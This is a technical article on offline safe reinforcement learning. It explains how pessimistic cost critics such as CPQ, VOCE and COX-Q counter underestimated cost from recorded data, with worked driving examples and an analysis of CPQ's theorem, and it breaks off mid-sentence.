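# Conservative cost critics and pessimistic constraint estimation in offline safe reinforcement learning

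## Learning within a cost budget from recorded data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which represents collisions, wear or anything else the designer wants to limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stays within a budget. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the program has to learn such a policy from a fixed set of records, some of them probably of unsafe behaviour, without trying anything out.

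Learning from recorded data suits cars and factories, where trying things out is dangerous or expensive. However, nobody can observe a new policy's cost until it is deployed. Until then, the cost has to be estimated from records of how other policies behaved, and the estimate can be far too low for actions that the records hardly cover. One family of methods therefore deliberately raises the estimated cost wherever the data give little evidence, a bias usually called pessimism.

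### The decision process and its two critics

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a nonnegative cost $c(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a cost budget $\kappa$. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

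Take a driving log. Several people drove some thousands of trips, and ten times a second the car stored its state (speed, position in the lane, distance to other vehicles), the driver's action (steering, throttle, brake), a reward for progress along the route and a cost. The cost is 100 in the step where a collision happens and 0 in every other step. The drivers taken together form the behaviour policy, written $\pi_\beta$: the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data. The task is to find a new policy $\pi$ that solves

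$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\kappa .$$

The constraint limits an average, so any single trip may still end in a crash. Leaving the discount aside, a budget of 8 allows eight collisions in a hundred trips, which is far too lax for a real road but keeps the arithmetic easy. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit on the average a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one that forbids violations at every step. Some recent work, including *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), drops the average and tries to identify the states from which a policy can avoid every future violation.

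A budget is comparable with cost estimates only if both use the same discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps a second, a collision one second ahead counts as about 90 and a collision ten seconds ahead as about 37. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard benchmark, which adds up the costs of an episode without discounting. If the expected cost is spread evenly over a trip of 1,000 steps, an undiscounted budget of 8 corresponds to a discounted budget of 0.8, so comparing discounted estimates with 8 makes the limit ten times too loose. In the examples below, the budget is 8 in discounted units.

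Most methods estimate the two sums with learned functions, usually neural networks. The reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$ predicts the discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and the cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. Training works through the Bellman update, which moves each prediction toward the recorded outcome of one step plus the discounted prediction for the next:

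$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_r(s',a')\big],\qquad Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose one record shows a car 15 metres behind a stopped lorry. The driver brakes lightly, incurs no cost, and is 14 metres away in the next state. If the cost critic currently predicts 10 for what the new policy would do at 14 metres, the target for the recorded action is $0+0.99\times10=9.9$. Updates like this carry the cost of a collision backwards through the log, from the crash to the decisions that led to it.

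### Actions that the log does not contain

The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$, $c$ and $s'$, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy under training. That policy might swerve onto the hard shoulder at 14 metres, even if no driver in the log ever did so. This is an out-of-distribution action, one that the dataset rarely or never contains in the given state. The network still outputs a value for it, extrapolated from other actions, and the update uses that value in the target for a state and action that the log does contain.

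Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how severe it can be on a simulated one-legged robot. In their most telling test, they trained two agents at the same time with the same algorithm and the same records, but only the first agent chose the actions that produced those records. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. An agent that overvalues an unknown action can correct the error by trying the action and seeing the result, but an agent limited to a fixed batch cannot. For cost, the harmful error is underestimation, and the consequence is worse. An online learner that underestimates the cost of the swerve hits the barrier once, records the cost and learns, whereas an offline learner keeps the low estimate until deployment.

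The error also spreads. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound the total error $\zeta_k$ after $k$ rounds of updating by the fresh error of the round, $\delta_k$, plus the discounted worst error at the next state:

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Training never directly reduces $\delta_k$ for actions outside the data, so the second term keeps spreading their errors to the other estimates. Adding more data does not necessarily help. Using expert recordings of a simulated running robot, Kumar and colleagues found enormous predicted values but negative actual returns, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. Similarly, extra trips by the same careful drivers provide little information about the swerve. The data need good coverage, which means representing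 the states and actions that matter, including unsafe ones.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat this gap between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, called distributional shift, as the central difficulty of the field. The early remedies they describe either keep the policy close to the data or use uncertainty estimates to measure how far it has moved from the data.

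### Why errors in cost do more damage

Both critics suffer from extrapolation, but a method uses their outputs differently. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, point out that a reward estimate can be quite wrong and still do its job, because improving a policy may require only the right order among actions. Add 50 to every predicted reward and the best action is still the best. A cost estimate has to stand comparison with a fixed number. Take 3 off every predicted cost, and an action that truly costs 10 passes a limit of 8, although the order of the actions is as correct as before. (Uneven reward errors do change the order, of course. The price is then a worse policy rather than a broken limit.)

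Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour of critic-based methods on their benchmark to the methods' sensitivity to errors in the cost estimate, in either direction. When the critic underestimates cost, the penalty nearly vanishes and the policy takes unsafe actions. When it overestimates cost, the policy earns less reward without becoming any safer, a failure known as over-conservatism.

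One might hope that high and low errors cancel out. They don't, because the policy chooses among the estimates. Suppose five actions are available and each truly costs 10:

| Action | True cost | Estimated cost | Within a budget of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | accepted |
| B | 10 | 9 | rejected |
| C | 10 | 10 | rejected |
| D | 10 | 11 | rejected |
| E | 10 | 13 | rejected |

The estimates average 10, so the critic is unbiased across the five actions. But the only action that passes, A, is the one whose cost the critic underestimates most. The policy picks A, whose estimated cost is seven eighths of the budget but whose true cost exceeds the budget by a quarter. The Bellman update then propagates the error to the preceding state, which receives a target of about 6.9 instead of 9.9.

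Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, state the general rule. If each estimate carries noise $\epsilon$ with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_c(s',a')+\epsilon\big)\Big]\le\min_{a'}Q_c(s',a').$$

The gap widens with the number of candidates. If the noise is normal and independent with a standard deviation of 2, and every action truly costs 10, the lowest of five estimates averages about 7.7 and the lowest of a hundred about 5. Gao and colleagues also measured the effect in two established algorithms for safe learning. The cost critic's predictions were consistently lower than the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Their agents could still gather experience, so these measurements do not come from the offline setting. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement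 Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also outside the offline setting, Li and Kooij (2026) similarly trace constraint violations partly to biased estimates of cumulative cost. But the inequality holds wherever the data come from, and offline there is no new experience to correct the low estimate. Keswani and colleagues point out that in the offline setting, minimising a hazard estimate over all possible actions brings in out-of-distribution ones and makes the hazard look smaller than it is.

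Many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower prediction, which guards against overestimating an action's value. Using the lower of two cost predictions, however, would underestimate the danger. Xu and colleagues therefore leave this step out of their cost critic, and Keswani and colleagues take the higher of two hazard estimates.

### Putting a price on cost

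The obvious way to build an offline safe method is to join two existing parts: an offline algorithm that keeps the policy near the data, and a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the budget. The multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ is an adjustable price on cost. Writing $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy, the constrained problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi\;V_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(V_c(\pi)-\kappa\big).$$

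While the cost exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ rises and increases the penalty for each unit of cost; when the cost is below the budget, $\lambda$ falls. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as ordinary reinforcement learning with the modified reward $r-\lambda\,(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa)$. With a budget of $\kappa=8$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the allowance per step, $(1-\gamma)\kappa$, is 0.08. If $\lambda=0.5$, a step without incident adds 0.04 to the reward and a collision subtracts almost 50.

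An online learner can adjust $\lambda$ using observed costs, such as the number of collisions, but an offline learner has to rely on estimated costs, so errors in the estimate affect $\lambda$. If the critic estimates a policy's cost at 7 when the true cost is 10 and the limit lies between them, $\lambda$ falls, which weakens the penalty on a policy that is already over the limit. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced an early offline method that alternated between fitting a policy to the data, estimating its cost from the same data and updating the multiplier. A similar problem appeared when Xu and colleagues extended this method to continuous control. It diverged on all three of their tasks, which they attribute to large errors for out-of-distribution actions.

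Later combinations start with an algorithm that restricts the policy. Fujimoto and colleagues' offline algorithm, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts the proposals slightly and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Kumar and colleagues' BEAR instead limits a sample-based distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. Adding a cost critic and a multiplier to these algorithms gives BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, the two simple baselines in much of the literature. Liu and colleagues' versions adjust the multiplier with a PID controller, a feedback rule that damps swings in the violation by reacting to its size, history and trend.

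Xu and colleagues argue that the two constraints in such a method can conflict. The expected cost must stay within the limit, and the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$ must stay within some tolerance $\xi$. Suppose half the trips in the log come from cautious drivers with an expected cost of 4, and half from aggressive drivers with an expected cost of 20. A policy that reproduces this mixture has an expected cost of 12. To meet a limit of 8, a policy must drive cautiously on at least three trips out of four. If each driver keeps to one style throughout a trip, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the log is then at least $0.75\ln1.5+0.25\ln0.5\approx0.13$, so no mixture of the two styles satisfies both constraints if $\xi$ is smaller than that.

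In their experiments, the conflict appeared during training. They used an even mix of transitions from a safe and an unsafe policy for simulated robots, with joint torque as the cost. BEAR-Lagrangian needs one multiplier for cost and another for divergence, and the two multipliers rose alternately until the reward hardly influenced the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian did better but oscillated during training. Lee and colleagues found the same conflict in small, randomly generated decision processes with a cost threshold of 0.1. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.11, all the baselines violated the threshold severely, including one that had benefited from staying close to the data when the behaviour policy was safe.

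Kumar and colleagues had described a weakness in this argument two years earlier. A policy can stay near the data by matching how often the drivers took each action, or by avoiding actions they practically never took. Only the first requires the policy to copy the aggressive half. The second allows a policy that always drives cautiously, since the log holds plenty of cautious driving. BEAR is designed for the second kind of closeness, but the distance it computes from samples only approximates it. So the conflict holds for methods that match frequencies, and for the rest it depends on how well they distinguish rare actions from absent ones.

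Even without any conflict, training a policy, its critics and a multiplier together is difficult because each depends on the others. Lee and colleagues call this joint training very unstable in practice, and Chemingui and colleagues report that it typically leads to oscillation or to a policy so cautious that it earns almost no reward. The underlying formulation, a cost limit plus a bound on divergence, is still the usual starting point, and Keswani and colleagues use it in November 2026 to describe the methods that constrain expected cost.

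### Cloning the safe trips

A much simpler method, BC-Safe, has turned out hard to beat. It discards every trip whose total cost exceeds the budget, then uses behaviour cloning on the rest, which means training a network by supervised learning to predict the driver's action from the state. It has no critic, so it has no extrapolated values, no selection among noisy estimates and no multiplier to tune. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study, because when an elaborate algorithm cannot beat it, the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates or the data may hold too little information for reliable improvement.

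Xu and colleagues had good reason to expect reinforcement learning to do better than cloning on safe trips, because deleting the aggressive trips also deletes whatever those drivers did well. A trip that ended in a collision may contain ten minutes of fast, safe motorway driving, and a method with good critics could combine that stretch with a cautious driver's town driving. Cloning on safe trips can't do this, and it requires filtering the data and training again whenever the cost limit changes.

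In practice, the critics have mostly not been good enough to deliver that advantage. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) found that BC-Safe stayed within budget on 12 of 15 benchmark tasks, compared with four for constraints penalized Q-learning and two for COptiDICE, the two methods that founded the pessimistic approach. Anyone building a pessimistic method should first run BC-Safe on the same data to check what the added complexity improves.

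BC-Safe, which imitates only safe trajectories, does not guarantee a safe policy either, and it needs a safety label on every trajectory. On a simulated swimming robot, Haroon and Fleming's BC-Safe policy had an average cost of 37 against a budget of 20. They attribute such failures to imitation errors and to the filter, which admits trajectories with costs right up to the budget and so leaves the policy no margin. Tight budgets seem to make this worse. With a budget of 5, Chemingui and colleagues found that BC-Safe exceeded the limit on seven of eight tasks. BEAR-Lagrangian also exceeded it on seven, by far larger amounts.

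### Two places to be pessimistic

To use the unsafe trips and the reward in them, a method has to estimate cost and correct for underestimates. Xu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, working at about the same time, made this correction in different parts of their methods.

Constraints penalized Q-learning, Xu and colleagues' method, adjusts the cost critic one action at a time, raising the predicted cost of actions that look unfamiliar until it exceeds the budget. In the table above, if action A's estimate is 7 only because of a lack of data, the method raises it above 8 and rules out A along with the rest. The method therefore depends on recognising which actions are unfamiliar, since it still allows a familiar action with a low estimate.

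COptiDICE, from Lee and colleagues, estimates the cost of the policy as a whole. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded costs, where each weight is how often the new policy would be in that state taking that action, divided by how often this occurs in the data. COptiDICE then reweights the records, within a set distance of the original data, to make the average as high as possible, and compares the result with the budget. A policy with a plain estimate of 7 fails if a modest shift toward the trips with collisions raises the estimate to 9 and that exceeds the budget.

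## Raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions

Constraints penalized Q-learning, or CPQ, adapts a technique that first served to keep reward estimates low. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the reward critic's training loss that lowers its predictions for actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$:

$$\min_{Q_r}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_r(s,a)-\mathcal T^\pi Q_r(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

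Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\mathcal T^\pi Q_r(s,a)$ is the target of the Bellman update. The first term lowers the predictions for actions from $\mu$, with strength $\alpha$. The second term keeps the predictions for recorded actions near their targets. The prediction for an action with thousands of records barely moves, because moving it would increase the squared error on all of them, while the prediction for a rare action moves a lot. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ puts the estimates in recorded states below the true values with high probability.

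A less severe version penalises only the difference between the average predictions for actions from $\mu$ and for the recorded actions. If $\mu$ is the policy, this version still underestimates the policy's average value, but it may overestimate the values of single actions.

A cautious estimate of cost is a high one, so the penalty changes sign. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) applied the reversed penalty to a critic that predicts the probability of failure, and used that critic to restrict what an agent tries during training. Failures occurred even when the threshold on predicted failure was zero, mainly because the critic's network was inaccurate early in training. The agent could learn from these failures, whereas an agent trained offline can't try actions and learn from the results.

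Simply reversing the less severe version raises the predicted cost of any action that is more frequent under the policy than in the data. In the log with equal numbers of cautious and aggressive drivers, a policy that always brakes early does so about twice as often as the drivers in the log. The penalty would therefore raise the predicted cost of early braking, even though the log contains thousands of examples of it. Xu and colleagues reject the plain reversal because it harms a policy whose actions are already in the data. CPQ first tests whether an action looks unfamiliar and raises its predicted cost only if it does.

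### The loss and the familiarity test

CPQ trains its cost critic with the loss

$$\min_{Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\mathcal T^\pi Q_c(s,a)\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary squared Bellman error, with the recorded cost in the target. In the second term, $\nu$ is a distribution over unfamiliar actions. A higher $Q_c$ for those actions lowers the loss, so training raises their estimated cost. Both terms use only states from the dataset, so the penalty offers no protection in states outside it.

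Generating unfamiliar actions directly is hard, so Xu and colleagues look for them among the actions that the policy proposes. To identify them, they train a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded states and actions. Its encoder network maps a state and action to a normal distribution over a short code $z$, and its decoder network reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training favours accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Familiar actions should therefore have codes near the centre of that distribution, with unfamiliar ones far out.

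The test measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action's code distribution and the standard normal, and flags the action if the divergence is at least a threshold $d$. For a code with one coordinate, mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(m^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.8$ and $d=1$, the test passes light braking with $m=0.5$, whose divergence is about 0.17, and flags a swerve with $m=3$, whose divergence is about 4.5.

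At every training step, CPQ draws several actions from the policy for each sampled state and runs the test on them. It then applies the penalty to the average predicted cost of the flagged actions. If it flags none, the loss is just the Bellman error.

Xu and colleagues name $d$ as the only hyperparameter that needs tuning. Recorded actions score above zero because a code has to carry some information about the action, and their scores tend to grow with the number of coordinates. A sensible starting value for $d$ is therefore a high percentile of the recorded actions' scores, rather than a value copied from another task. If $d$ is too low, the test flags familiar actions and makes them look dangerous. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments, where the policy's cost sometimes stayed below the limit because the test had flagged actions that were in the data.

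If $d$ is too high, unfamiliar actions pass. Some may pass at any threshold, because the encoder is also a network trained only on the log. Its output for a swerve unlike anything in the log is an extrapolation and may land near the centre. Xu and colleagues suggest using more advanced detectors.

The strength $\alpha$ adjusts automatically, rising as long as the average cost estimate for flagged actions is below a target. Xu and colleagues set this target at 1.5 times the budget in all their tasks, so a budget of 8 gives a target of 12.

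### How far the estimates rise

If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the effect of the penalty can be worked out exactly. Within a state, action $a$ enters the squared error with weight $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, its share of the data, and enters the penalty with weight $\nu(a\mid s)$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$2\pi_\beta\,\big(Q_c^{\text{new}}-\mathcal T^\pi Q_c^{\text{old}}\big)-\alpha\nu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_c^{\text{new}}=\mathcal T^\pi Q_c^{\text{old}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}.$$

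Each update adds a surcharge of $\frac{\alpha}{2}\nu/\pi_\beta$ to the ordinary target. The rarer an action is in the data, the larger its surcharge.

Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy. Once the estimates stop changing, they satisfy $\hat Q_c=c+\gamma P^\pi\hat Q_c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\nu/\pi_\beta$. The true costs satisfy $Q_c=c+\gamma P^\pi Q_c$. Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving for the difference gives

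$$\hat Q_c=Q_c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}.$$

The inverse equals $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$, so it adds up the discounted penalties that the policy is expected to incur from now on. The penalty therefore has the same effect as an extra cost in the environment each time the policy takes a flagged action.

This formula is the first half of Xu and colleagues' Theorem 1. The second half gives a value of $\alpha$ that raises the estimated cost of every unfamiliar action to at least the budget $\kappa$. An action is unfamiliar here if $\pi_\beta/\nu\le\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$, meaning that it is much less frequent in the data than under $\nu$. The stated condition, roughly $\alpha\ge2\epsilon\max\,(\kappa-Q_c)(I-\gamma P^\pi)$, relies on a claim in the proof that all entries of $I-\gamma P^\pi$ are non-negative. This claim is wrong because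 the off-diagonal entries are those of $-\gamma P^\pi$, which are zero or negative.

It is the inverse that has only non-negative entries, as the series shows, and this is enough for a repair. The series begins with $I$ and every later term is non-negative, so the total surcharge is at least the immediate one. For an unfamiliar action, $\nu/\pi_\beta\ge1/\epsilon$, and therefore

$$\hat Q_c\ge Q_c+\frac{\alpha}{2\epsilon},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\alpha\ge2\epsilon\,(\kappa-Q_c)\ \text{ suffices for }\ \hat Q_c\ge\kappa .$$

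Nobody knows the true $Q_c$, but costs are non-negative, so $\alpha\ge2\epsilon\kappa$ is always enough.

### How the penalty reaches familiar actions

Xu and colleagues expect a suitable $\alpha$ to raise the cost estimates of out-of-distribution actions and leave the others unchanged. Under their formula, this holds only if the policy never later takes an action flagged as out-of-distribution. Otherwise, the Bellman update passes the increase back to every action that might precede the flagged one.

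For example, a process might have one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$, that both lead back to it. Every step costs 0.05 whichever action the policy takes, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the true cost of both actions is $0.05/(1-0.9)=0.5$. Action $b$ makes up 5% of the data, the policy takes it 20% of the time, and the whole penalty falls on it. With $\alpha=0.1$, the surcharge on $b$ is $0.05\times1/0.05=1$, and $a$ has none.

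After either action, the policy takes $b$ with probability 0.2 at each later step, so the expected future surcharge is $0.2\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.2\times9=1.8$. This raises the estimate for the familiar action $a$ to $0.5+1.8=2.3$ and the estimate for $b$ to $0.5+1+1.8=3.3$. Both estimates exceed the budget of 2, so the constraint rules out both actions, although the true cost of each is a quarter of the budget.

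Changing $\alpha$ changes the outcome as follows:

| $\alpha$ | Where the value comes from | Estimate for $a$ | Estimate for $b$ | Within a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | condition as printed in Theorem 1 | 0.77 | 0.92 | both |
| 0.07 | set by hand | 1.76 | 2.46 | only $a$ |
| 0.089 | automatic tuning to 1.5 times the budget | 2.1 | 3.0 | neither |
| 0.1 | the example above | 2.3 | 3.3 | neither |
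| 0.15 | repaired condition | 3.2 | 4.7 | neither |

The first row uses the printed condition, interpreted as the matrix applied to the shortfall $\kappa-Q_c$. It fails to raise the estimated cost of $b$ to the budget, so the error in the proof matters. The repaired condition raises the estimate far more than necessary because it leaves out future surcharges, which also raise it. Only values of $\alpha$ between about 0.054 and 0.083 reject $b$ and keep $a$. The automatic tuning also misses this range because it depends only on the flagged action.

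The leak grows quickly with the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that takes $b$ 1% of the time adds 0.99 to the estimate for $a$, about as much as the direct penalty on $b$. The leak therefore affects long-horizon tasks most, and these are common in driving and robotics. Tracking the average estimates for recorded and flagged actions separately helps detect the leak. If the average for recorded actions rises along with the average for flagged ones, and the recorded costs do not explain the rise, the penalty is leaking.

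The leak shrinks if the policy moves away from $b$, and the estimate for $a$ returns to 0.5 once the policy drops $b$ entirely. Whether the policy moves depends on how it uses the estimates. They still differ by 1, so a method that compares them can select $a$, but a method that only checks each estimate against the budget rejects both actions. CPQ's reward update uses such a budget check. CPQ also penalises only actions that the policy currently proposes, so the penalty on $b$ disappears once the policy drops it, and the estimate for $b$ can then fall until the policy proposes $b$ again.

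### Actions with no record at all

Theorem 1 assumes that every penalised action appears in the data at least occasionally. In the example, $b$ makes up 5% of the records. If no driver ever swerved onto the hard shoulder, $\pi_\beta$ is zero for the swerve and the ratio $\nu/\pi_\beta$ is undefined. If the cost estimates were stored in a table, no squared error would hold the swerve's entry in place, and the penalty would raise it without limit. The theorem therefore covers rare actions but not the swerve that motivated the method. The problem is worse with continuous steering angles, because hardly any exact action occurs twice, and "occasionally" has to refer to a smooth density estimated from the records.

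In a neural network, raising the predicted cost of the swerve also changes the predictions for similar actions, because they share the same weights. This can be useful, since penalising a few sampled swerves may also raise the predicted cost of swerves that the policy did not sample. It can also raise the predicted cost of firm but ordinary steering. Xu and colleagues describe their trained cost critic as distorted for this reason, with high values extending to actions near the edge of the data. This spillover adds to the leak through the Bellman update, and a more accurate familiarity test would not remove either effect.

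### Penalising a chosen distribution

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VOCE*, use almost the same loss without a familiarity test. They choose a distribution $\pi_R$ intended to produce unknown actions and raise the cost of whatever it generates, with weight $\chi$:

$$\min_{Q_c}\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c-\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi Q_c\big)^2\Big]-\chi\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi_R}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

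The surcharge is now $\chi\,\pi_R/\hat\pi_\beta$, where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy estimated from the data. The hat on $\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi$ means that the Bellman target is also estimated from the data. In Theorem 1 the target is exact, but a target computed from a few records may be too low by chance. Guan and colleagues adopt the error bound that Kumar and colleagues used for reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the target is at most $C\,C_{\max}/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}\big)$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$, $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the randomness of the process and on $\delta$.

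The estimate is an upper bound on the true cost if the surcharge outweighs this error everywhere:

$$\chi\;\ge\;\frac{C\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\left[\frac{\pi_R(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The argument is the same as in the repair of Theorem 1. If the surcharge minus the error is non-negative for every pair, it stays non-negative when multiplied by a matrix with no negative entries. But while CPQ's theorem places the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the budget, whatever their true cost, VOCE's places the estimate above the true cost, which may be well within the budget.

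The condition is hard to meet. An action that $\pi_R$ never samples has no surcharge, so no finite $\chi$ satisfies the condition for it, and $\pi_R$ must therefore cover familiar actions as well as unfamiliar ones. The required surcharge is also very large. In the driving log, $C_{\max}=100$ and $\gamma=0.99$. With $C=1$ for illustration, an action with 10,000 records in the same state needs a surcharge of 100 each time the policy takes it, while the budget for the whole trip is 8, so a critic that met the condition would rule out nearly every action.

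In practice, Guan and colleagues tune $\chi$ by gradient steps, and their training curves on a simulated button-pressing task show it falling toward zero as the policy converges. The required value depends on the record counts, which do not change during training, so a weight near zero is unlikely to satisfy the condition. The bound explains why the penalty shifts cost estimates in the right direction, but its guarantee does not extend to the trained critic.

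The experiments are better evidence that the penalty helps. Guan and colleagues removed it and retrained on four simulated navigation tasks, with three random seeds each. Reward stayed about the same or rose, and cost exceeded the limit on some tasks. Even with the penalty, the method struggled to stay within the limit on the button-pressing tasks when the dataset contained few safe trajectories, though its cost was lower than that of the three comparison methods.

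### Several critics, quantiles and remembered danger

CPQ and VOCE both require deciding which actions to penalise. A simpler approach is to train several cost critics with different random initialisations and use the largest prediction. In the earlier example, the lowest of five noisy estimates averaged about 7.7 for actions that truly cost 10. Replacing each estimate with the larger of two independent ones raises that average to about 9.2, which removes most of the underestimation without a detector or a penalty weight.

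The calculation depends on the critics making independent errors. Critics that share data and architecture may extrapolate in the same way, and if both underestimate the cost, the larger estimate is still too low. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that their method, COX-Q, has a related weakness, because strongly correlated training signals may reduce the disagreement between critics on nearly out-of-distribution samples.

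Li, Kooij and Spaan's experiments include several such conservative baselines, all trained by interacting with a simulator. One driving experiment compared an ordinary method with a multiplier to CAL, which adds a conservative cost estimate and a stronger penalty for violations. In 2,000 test drives per scenario, collisions fell from 194 with the ordinary method to 186 with CAL when overtaking, from 33 to 23 at an intersection and from 55 to 36 at a T-junction. At the T-junction, CAL also ran out of time on 17 drives, while the ordinary method never did. Each method was trained only once, and CAL differs in two respects, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the cost estimate alone. There is less evidence for offline use, although Keswani and colleagues' offline method takes the higher of two hazard estimates.

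COX-Q uses truncated quantile critics. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles of the future cost instead of a single average. The method pools the quantiles of all critics and drops the lowest few before averaging. Suppose two critics predict five quantiles each, and the ten pooled values are seven zeros, 10, 20 and 40. Their average is 7. Dropping the two lowest values raises it to 8.75, so an action that seemed to fit a cost budget of 8 no longer does.

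Truncation raises the estimated cost of actions whose predicted costs are widely spread, whether or not data on those actions are scarce. It therefore raises the estimate for a familiar manoeuvre with a small, well-documented chance of a collision, but leaves it low for an unfamiliar swerve if every critic predicts a cost close to zero. Li, Kooij and Spaan also found that truncation can suppress learning when costs and rewards are sparse, so on their navigation tasks they kept all the quantiles and guided the policy with an upper estimate of the average over the worst outcomes. The bias of the cost estimates on those tasks converged to about zero, but only after a phase of underestimation in which the agent exceeded its cost limit. They tested COX-Q only with online interaction, so its value for a fixed dataset is unknown.

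Gao and colleagues change the cost signal instead of the critic. Their method, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and charges an additional, intrinsic cost for coming near them again. It projects each state to a short vector $f(s)$, finds the nearest stored vectors $f(s_i)$ and computes

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\xi}{\lVert f(s)-f(s_i)\rVert^2+\xi}},\qquad\xi=0.001 .$$

The Bellman target then uses $c+\beta c^I$ instead of $c$. A stored state at distance 0 contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance 0.1 contributes 0.09, and one at distance 1 contributes 0.001. The extra cost is therefore confined to states close to past accidents.

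That is almost the reverse of what CPQ does. MICE raises the estimated cost of known dangers, but adds nothing to the estimate for a swerve into a part of the road that nobody ever drove on. It could still help offline with costly states that the log contains but the critic underestimates, since the memory could be filled from the log. The method's safeguard against excessive caution is harder to use offline. MICE lowers $\beta$ when the critic overestimates cost and raises it when the critic underestimates, and it measures the error by comparing the critic with costs from new trips under the current policy, which an offline learner does not have. Gao and colleagues designed and tested MICE for safe exploration, with the agent interacting throughout.

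### The costliest critic that still fits the data

Many different critics can fit the same records, because the records say nothing about absent actions. One principled form of pessimism is to pick, from all the critics that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, the one that makes the policy look worst. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this for cost with the loss

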